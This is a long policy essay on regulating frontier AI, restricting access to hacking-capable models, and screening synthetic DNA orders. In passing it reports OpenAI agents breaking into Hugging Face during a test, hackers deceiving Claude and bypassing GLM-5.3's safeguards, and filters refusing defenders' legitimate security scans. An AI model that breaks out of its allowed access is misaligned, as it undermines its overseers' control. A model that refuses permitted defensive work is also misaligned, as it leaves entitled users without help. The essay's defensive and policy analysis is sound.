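Anthropic's proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), is closer to the House draft than to the Senate one. It would require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of each model's tests, and would make it illegal to lie about following the plan. The developer would still decide whether to release a model. The proposal would be cheap to enforce and would expose a company that broke its plan, but it would not stop a release if the plan itself was too weak.

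The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, exposed a gap in all of these plans. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the House draft, responded by seeking rules on containment. In August he was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Congress had not enacted a federal standard by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January and will have to be reintroduced. Democrats did well in the November elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation, and he can veto a bill. For that reason, *The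 New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

### What would happen to state laws

Many supporters of a federal law expect to have to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for it. Developers would like a single set of rules because they train a model once and sell it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. But states have passed most of the AI laws in the United States, and a weak federal law could cancel them without putting much in their place.

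The House draft would displace state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, after which states could legislate again unless Congress extended the ban. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* interprets the draft as leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. On that reading, California's SB 53 would probably lose much of its force, while Colorado's rules on biased automated decisions would probably survive. Since the draft has its own transparency duties and adds outside audits, this seems a fair exchange, provided CAISI enforces them.

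It may still fail, because preemption has opponents in both parties. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a moratorium on state AI rules that Cruz had put into a budget bill, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in the House, called preemption a "non-starter" when the June draft appeared.

The wording also matters for lawsuits, because injury law in the United States is mostly state law. A clause that displaced every state rule affecting AI development could end negligence claims against developers and stop state courts from adopting strict liability. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would avoid this by preempting only some state AI rules, letting states give greater protection, and preserving laws that apply to everybody. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate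 Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) points out that this may leave states too much room for the bill to create the single rulebook it promises.

### Objections to approval

Regulators may not know enough to decide. In the example, the regulator needs estimates of the probability of danger, the harm and how much a test will reveal. Faivre and Cen's doubts about measuring catastrophic risk therefore apply to approval as much as to taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues reply that the developer does not know the answer either, and that the test is meant to give both sides information neither had. This is a good answer for harms that show up quickly, such as fraud, but a poor one for a rare catastrophe, because a test of 70,500 users would probably not reveal a danger that only one user in ten million would trigger.

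Approval may also protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and test staff and can keep selling their existing models while a newcomer waits for a decision. The economists acknowledge that large companies may capture the regulator and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation. Their 2024 revision also cites work by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li, who find that the interests of regulators and established firms can align because both benefit from the status quo. A revenue threshold like the one in the House draft spares start-ups the expense, but it exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's capabilities, which the Senate negotiators appear to prefer, would cover that company and require it to pay for the approval process.

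A more serious problem is that the test itself can do harm. If the system in the example is dangerous, 70,500 test users cause about $705 million of damage before the regulator withdraws it. The economic model may understate the harm, because it assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for political polarisation or spam, but a single user could start a pandemic, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when the research model had no customers. For such dangers, a small beta test may be nearly as risky as a full release.

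The natural response is to test a system in stages, starting in a sandbox, and to let the public try it only after it has passed. A rule would then have to cover the company's own tests. The Senate draft's duty of care might cover them, but its power to block a system reportedly applies at release.

The last difficulty is foreign competition. The government could refuse a foreign company permission to sell a model in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading the weights. In Tan's model of the race, a burden on one side can also let the other go first. In their 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues argue that countries can act alone when the harm stays inside their borders. American regulators can deal with a chatbot that exploits lonely people in Ohio, for example, whatever China does. Guerreiro and colleagues think countries have to cooperate on cyberattacks and pandemics,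 which cross borders. Even without cooperation, blocking a dangerous domestic model would remove one source of risk. It would be worthwhile if foreign models were less capable or if a foreign rival would not take the blocked model's place.

### Strengthening society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would put more effort into preparing society for AI than into predicting which model will be dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they regard AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they believe the timing of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's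 performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

If they are right, governments have some time to adapt, but it will help only if they use it to reform their institutions. The three call societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can work on paper when its network fails is more resilient than one that has to turn patients away, whether the failure was caused by a criminal, a rogue agent or a burst pipe.

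Kapoor and Narayanan had made part of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so a filter on incoming email may stop more fraud than a safeguard in the model. They also warned that restricting powerful models to a few companies makes society depend on those companies never failing. An approval system has a similar weakness because everybody relies on the regulator's judgement. Resilience still helps after the regulator has made a mistake.

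Resilience does little against threats such as nuclear weapons, as Curl and Rozenshtein accept. It also leaves the externality in place if hospitals, banks and taxpayers pay for the defences while developers keep the revenue. A tax on frontier developers could fund some of the defences, and a government could set a tax for this purpose without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe.

The economists' model suggests that approval and resilience work well together. Suppose better defences halved the harm in the example, from $10,000 to $5,000 per user. Testing would be cheaper, so the regulator could allow all 200,000 users, and the expected benefit under a working test rule would rise by $37 million, from $28 million to $65 million. With no rule, the expected loss would fall by $500 million, from $800 million to $300 million.

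## Limiting who may use models that can hack

Hospitals and software companies need time to strengthen their defences, and a developer can provide it by letting them use a dangerous model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and describes as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. To give defenders what it called a "head start", the company offered the model to organisations that write or run important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of selling it to the public.

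The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also joined. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then opened the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its requirements. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by early October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its other vetting scheme into three tiers of access.

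### From application to ban

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is only for vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards seem to affect most customers little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

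A security team that wants the stronger version has to show who it is and how it will use the model. OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Its *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants to provide extra identification and details of their professional work, and states that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests and usually add a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks whatever looks dangerous. OpenAI makes its classifiers less strict for vetted customers, so an engineer looking for security holes in her company's payroll system is less likely to be refused. She still may not use the model to steal data, make or spread malicious software, or test systems without permission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

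The developer then monitors what approved customers do. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default so that it can check them for misuse, but some customers don't want a supplier to hold their code. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an alternative, announced in September, that combines automated monitoring with no data retention. The records stay on the customer's own systems, and the checks run there. Until this is available, some vetted security customers who already had a no-retention agreement with Anthropic may use Mythos 5.2 on those terms, which leaves a gap in the monitoring of the company's strongest hacking model.

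If the checks reveal misuse, the developer can close the account.

### What a law could require

Companies themselves set nearly all the limits on who may use models that can hack. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not specify which customers they may accept. A developer could drop its identity checks if a competitor without them were winning customers.

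*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens in June 2026, and that Anthropic then suspended Fable 5. The government later lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations. Citizenship is a crude test because it excludes legitimate foreign users, such as a Finnish hospital's security staff, while still allowing access to American fraudsters.

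A better law would focus on steps that an inspector can verify. It could require developers of models above a set level of hacking ability to identify their customers, as banks already must, keep records for a fixed period, and notify the authorities when they close an account over a serious attack. It could also guarantee the people who maintain critical software early access to these models. Filters are harder to regulate because developers change them often. A regulator could instead cap the share of harmful test requests that get through, and have outsiders measure it. Liability for users' misuse would give developers a reason to do much of this without a detailed rule.

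### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By mid-November, the public record for 2026 contained more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

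Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
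| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review. It says that human checking limits the speed of the whole process. Anthropic offers projects free scans (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026), which moves much of the checking to the maintainers who sign up.

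*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed on 22 May. Maintainers fixed 532 more over the next 164 days, a little over three a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial.

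Critics count even fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the count of 217 includes only entries that Anthropic's ledger lists as "fixed", while the count of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

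Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Those fixes could be most of Glasswing's benefit, but outsiders can't check them. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

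Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers have exploited only two of them, which Garrity takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would also result in few exploited flaws, because defenders usually publish a flaw together with its fix.

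His point about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so either curl is unusual or the reports that skip review are much worse. KIberblick adds that curl gets so many reports that, since 26 October, it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits to teams that find and fix flaws, but credits pay for more use of its models, and projects like curl lack people to read the results.

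Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes the details. From 2027, it will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. By VulnCheck's figures, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in early September to 1,670 in early November, which suggests that this already happens. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals can find them too. But if maintainers miss the shorter deadline, criminals may learn about an unfixed flaw two months sooner.

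### The PHP flaws of October

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In autumn 2026, security researchers auditing it with models from OpenAI and Google found and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word leaked early, and many people feared attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of large-scale attacks on real sites.

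As far as anyone knows, defenders found and fixed the flaws before attackers discovered them. Their lead was short, because attackers had working methods within five days of the fix, and any site that hadn't installed it by then was exposed. The BBC has staff who can restrict a site in an emergency, but a small business such as a bakery usually doesn't. The lack of reported attacks by 26 October also doesn't rule out undetected ones.

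The case is only weak evidence for restricted access. It shows that AI can help defenders find a flaw before attackers do, but the attackers might have been just as slow if the models had been open to everyone. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats that month's run of critical flaws, in PHP and elsewhere, as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert, an AI researcher who has argued against banning open models, also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like "the system working".

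### Caught, missed and stolen

The best-known case of misuse reported by a developer dates from September 2025, when Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and told the authorities, as it explains in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had posed as a legitimate security firm. Claude had no way to check this, but a vetting scheme might have exposed the deception.

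Such reports leave out the misuse that nobody noticed. If a developer bans 50 hackers one year and 100 the next, the number of hackers may have doubled, or the monitoring may have improved. A regulator could estimate how many hackers go unnoticed by planting testers among the developer's customers. Suppose the developer catches 30 of 40 testers who pretend to be hackers, and bans 90 real hackers in the same period. If real hackers are as easy to catch as the testers, there were about 120 of them and 30 got away. Real hackers are probably better at hiding, so the true number would be higher.

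A criminal can also get around the vetting by stealing the login of someone who passed it. This risk grows with the number of approved customers. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of having a login stolen (an invented figure), a programme with 50 members has about a 40% chance of at least one theft, and a programme with 200 members has an 87% chance. Monitoring is the main protection, but it requires someone to check the records for unusual activity, such as a hospital's account suddenly being used to research foreign banks.

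### Defenders who get refused

Filters also block people who are under attack, as Hugging Face found in July. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one just to scan a program for weaknesses.

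Vetting should solve this for large security teams, but only if they apply before they need it. A small hospital that finds an intruder in its network cannot wait for a developer to approve an application. Developers could let organisations register in advance for emergency use, or run a telephone line whose staff can lift the filters for a few hours. A law that made vetting compulsory would need a similar provision, or it would push more defenders towards the open-weight models it was meant to restrict.

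### How long the head start lasts

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the network attacks, it matched a model that was nearly seven months old. In 2025, open-weight models had trailed the best models by six to ten months. The American agency CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

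AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's much larger jump in April. Z.ai soon nearly matched it with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

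Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that attackers can easily bypass the model's safeguards and that using it makes them significantly more capable. They also accept that defenders can benefit. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai.

Anthropic has since released stronger models to its vetted customers, so each generation gives defenders a new lead of several months. The lead only helps if they use it to fix flaws, and maintainers who need years to clear a backlog will not finish in five months. It helps a company like Microsoft more, because Microsoft can fix its own products as soon as it finds the flaws.

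There is little evidence so far that GLM-5.3 has caused harm. Blanco cites Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model in more than a month. This is some evidence against serious harm, but investigators would have trouble making such an attribution because a model running on a criminal's own server leaves no records with its developer.

### Checks by cloud companies

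Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but with 320 billion parameters it is far too large to run on an ordinary laptop. Many criminals would therefore have to rent servers from a cloud company, which could check who they are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such checks for very large purchases of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with hacking.

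Thresholds based on computing power would catch few hackers, because using a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a criminal's bill would look like any small customer's.

Identity checks on every customer would cover an attacker, but they would burden millions of honest people, and the attacker could still use a stolen account, a provider in another country or his own machines. The checks would probably help more after an attack than before it, because if police traced the attack to a rented server, the cloud company could tell them who had paid for it.

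### Openness and restriction

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies should not control these tools. A volunteer who maintains a library that banks depend on may never pass a vetting process designed for banks. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can also keep its data private, and no supplier or foreign government can take the model away. Closed models offer no such guarantee, as Anthropic's customers abroad learned in June.

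*When Guardrails Go Wrong* goes further and argues that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, with Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as its example. It accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying against competitors in the name of safety. Lawfare repeats a claim by an anonymous source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies ask for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The companies do have a commercial motive, but two government institutes without that motive confirmed how quickly open models are catching up in hacking.

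The main argument for restriction is that nobody can undo an open release. AISI notes that the developer can no longer improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters the same day if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the debate focuses too much on keeping the best models away from attackers, who can already do a great deal with open ones. He is right about abilities that have already spread, but delaying the release of a new one still helps if defenders can use the time. Open developers can delay releases too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). That is a sensible precedent, but two weeks is less than half the time that Anthropic will give maintainers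 to fix a single serious flaw.

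## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but a person who gets dangerous biological advice from one still has to turn it into something physical, which often means buying DNA. Laboratories order DNA by entering a genetic sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. The company can screen the order by comparing the sequence with lists of dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

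Screening predates concern about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed that they could synthesize poliovirus chemically. Private groups wrote screening software a few years later, and suppliers used it voluntarily. AI may increase the number of people who know what to order. On 3 June 2026, researchers, former officials and others published an open letter calling for compulsory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

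The AI companies were asking for a rule that would mostly bind DNA suppliers. Even if AI models make an attack easier, the suppliers and their customers would pay for the screening. Leaders of American DNA companies also signed the letter, for commercial reasons discussed below.

### From order to refusal

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, and their order is its sequence. When a graduate student orders a fragment of an influenza gene, the supplier's software compares each stretch of it with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. The 2024 US framework initially set the length of each stretch at 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). A stretch that contributes to disease or codes for a toxin is called a "sequence of concern". Suppliers can exempt sequences that match a listed organism but pose no known risk, because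 even a deadly microbe has many genes for routine functions.

If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews it and checks the customer. The student gives her name, her university and the purpose of the order. The supplier confirms that her laboratory studies influenza, then ships the DNA. If the university had never heard of her, the supplier would refuse the order and report it.

Dangerous orders are so rare that nearly every alarm is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier gets 100,000 orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 1,000 honest customers to find one attacker. At an hour each, this would take one employee about half a year. More sensitive software that flagged 2% would double the work, and hurried reviewers would probably approve more orders without looking closely.

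Someone could evade screening by splitting a dangerous sequence into fragments and ordering them from different companies, since each supplier sees only its own orders. Suppliers could counter this by sending suspicious fragments to a shared system that compares them without exposing customers' trade secrets.

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier reviews the order. The seller therefore has to check the buyer before the sale, and the machine has to screen each job. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to report suspicious purchases and protect the machines against hacking (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Manufacturers*, 2024).

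### The American rules

The White House issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in April 2024. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) Laboratories with federal grants for life sciences research would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and laboratories then waited 18 months to learn what would follow.

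The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as backed by verification and penalties. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, works on nuclear and biological security.) Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that NIST has verified, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The screening systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will test suppliers with mock attacks. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

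New benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a reason to supervise what their staff buy. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

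*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but thought an attacker could still get round the 50-nucleotide limit by splitting orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but does not require them to.

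The larger gap is that the policy covers only people and organisations with federal research money, which a terrorist does not need to order DNA. The policy can affect him only if suppliers that serve universities find it simpler to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen. NIST's work under the policy also depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a later president can rewrite the policy.

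A statute could close these gaps, and Congress has three relevant bills. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, which must require a system to detect orders split across suppliers. The department would test suppliers at random intervals, and violators could owe up to $750,000. To limit the burden of false alarms, the bill would exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks and let suppliers offer established universities a faster review. That is reasonable, though a faster review would also make it easier for a dangerous person who works at a university to get harmful DNA.

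A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*). A narrower bill on technical standards went from the House to the Senate in July (BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*). None of the three had become law by early December, and they face the same January deadline as the AI bills. NTI wants the sponsors of the two broader bills to combine them and pass the result early in the new Congress.

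California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027. The law covers suppliers that make DNA in California or sell it there, whether or not the customer has a federal grant. They must follow the 2024 framework, including the steps it only says they "should" take, and publicly state that they follow it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a full year, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026).

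The legislature tied the law to the September 2024 version of the framework and barred any successor from replacing it automatically. Five weeks after the signing, the federal government dropped that version. Until the legislature amends the law, suppliers in California will therefore have to follow an old standard under state law and a new one for federally funded customers. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* credits the state with acting but argues for a single national standard, since buyers can easily evade rules that vary by state.

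### Britain and the European Union

The UK government's 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country, including privately funded laboratories. Its scope is wider than the American policy's, but it is voluntary. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law. One option was to amend existing legislation to require suppliers to verify that customers were legitimate and report suspicious ones to the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

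The European Commission put screening into the biotechnology law it proposed in December 2025. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes that law as must-pass, which would make it harder for opponents to remove screening. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it binds any company. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares compulsory screening with two milder options: voluntary guidance and conditions on EU research funding and procurement. Such conditions would resemble the American policy and, like it, would not cover privately funded buyers.

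### When AI rewrites a protein

Lists work best against genes already identified as dangerous. But a protein's effect depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can generate unfamiliar sequences that should fold into nearly the same shape. Software that checks for similarity to a known sequence may miss these sequences.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports a test of this problem led by Microsoft researchers. The team used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then checked how many of the versions would be flagged by four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

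The programs varied widely, and one missed more than three quarters of the altered versions. The researchers warned suppliers and software makers before publishing, and most of the programs received updates. After the updates, the programs caught an average of 72% of all the altered versions and 97% of those that seemed most likely to work.

The 97% matters more, because an altered toxin that does not work is harmless. But the researchers relied on a computer's prediction of which proteins would work, and laboratory tests might have produced different results. The remaining 3% is also a weakness, since an attacker needs to get only one working sequence past screening, although finding out which one works would take laboratory skill.

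The researchers left the sensitive data and some details of the method out of the published paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds this material and decides who may see it, with stricter checks for the more dangerous parts. This resembles the vetting of customers for hacking models. Other scientists cannot freely check the results, but publishing the sequences would have given attackers a list of what the software had missed.

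The updates did not solve the problem, because design tools keep improving. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites NIST's view that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools cannot detect. Guidance from HHS (2023), the US health department, had already recommended ways to identify sequences designed to get around the lists. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would have NIST develop software that predicts what a sequence does, and would let officials quickly add newly discovered threats to the list.

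NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early demonstration of a hidden watermark that can be added to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that found the watermark would know that the sequence came from an AI tool, but it could conclude nothing from a missing watermark, because an attacker would choose a tool that doesn't add one.

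### How much AI helps beginners

The case for screening partly depends on whether AI makes beginners more dangerous. Recent trials found that AI helped a great deal with plans and written answers, but much less with hands-on laboratory work.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a real attacker.

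Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert results were available. Almost 90% of them said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

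In laboratory work, however, AI gave beginners no clear advantage. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly gave 153 beginners either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the main stages of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

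So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and a beginner with a model from late 2026 might do considerably better.

These results support controls on the physical step. If AI gives many people a good plan but few can carry it out, the plan is no longer the main obstacle, and it makes sense to protect the obstacles that remain. The results also suggest that screening has to work against skilled people, since they are the most likely to be able to use the DNA.

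### Cost, gaps and suppliers abroad

Screening requires suppliers to pay for software and staff, and it makes honest customers wait longer. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) says free tools have made screening much cheaper, and cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. That ratio cannot be precise, because it depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure.

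An easier question is how small a benefit would justify the cost. Suppose screening costs $50 million a year and an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion (both invented figures). Screening then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 200,000. Someone who doubts that screening would stop most attackers could still believe it lowers the risk by that much.

The next objection is that some suppliers do not screen. A supplier that screens pays the whole cost of a benefit that everybody shares, and it may lose customers to cheaper rivals that do not. This explains why Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks support the Cotton–Klobuchar bill (press release, Senator Cotton's office). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit,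 among the risks. Large suppliers could press for requirements that small ones cannot afford. Free tools and a common test of results reduce that danger.

Even if most suppliers screen orders, a persistent attacker can still have a good chance of finding one that will ship. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field: more than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being refused. But if refusal had no consequences, he could try again, and three attempts would give him a 63% chance of getting the order shipped.

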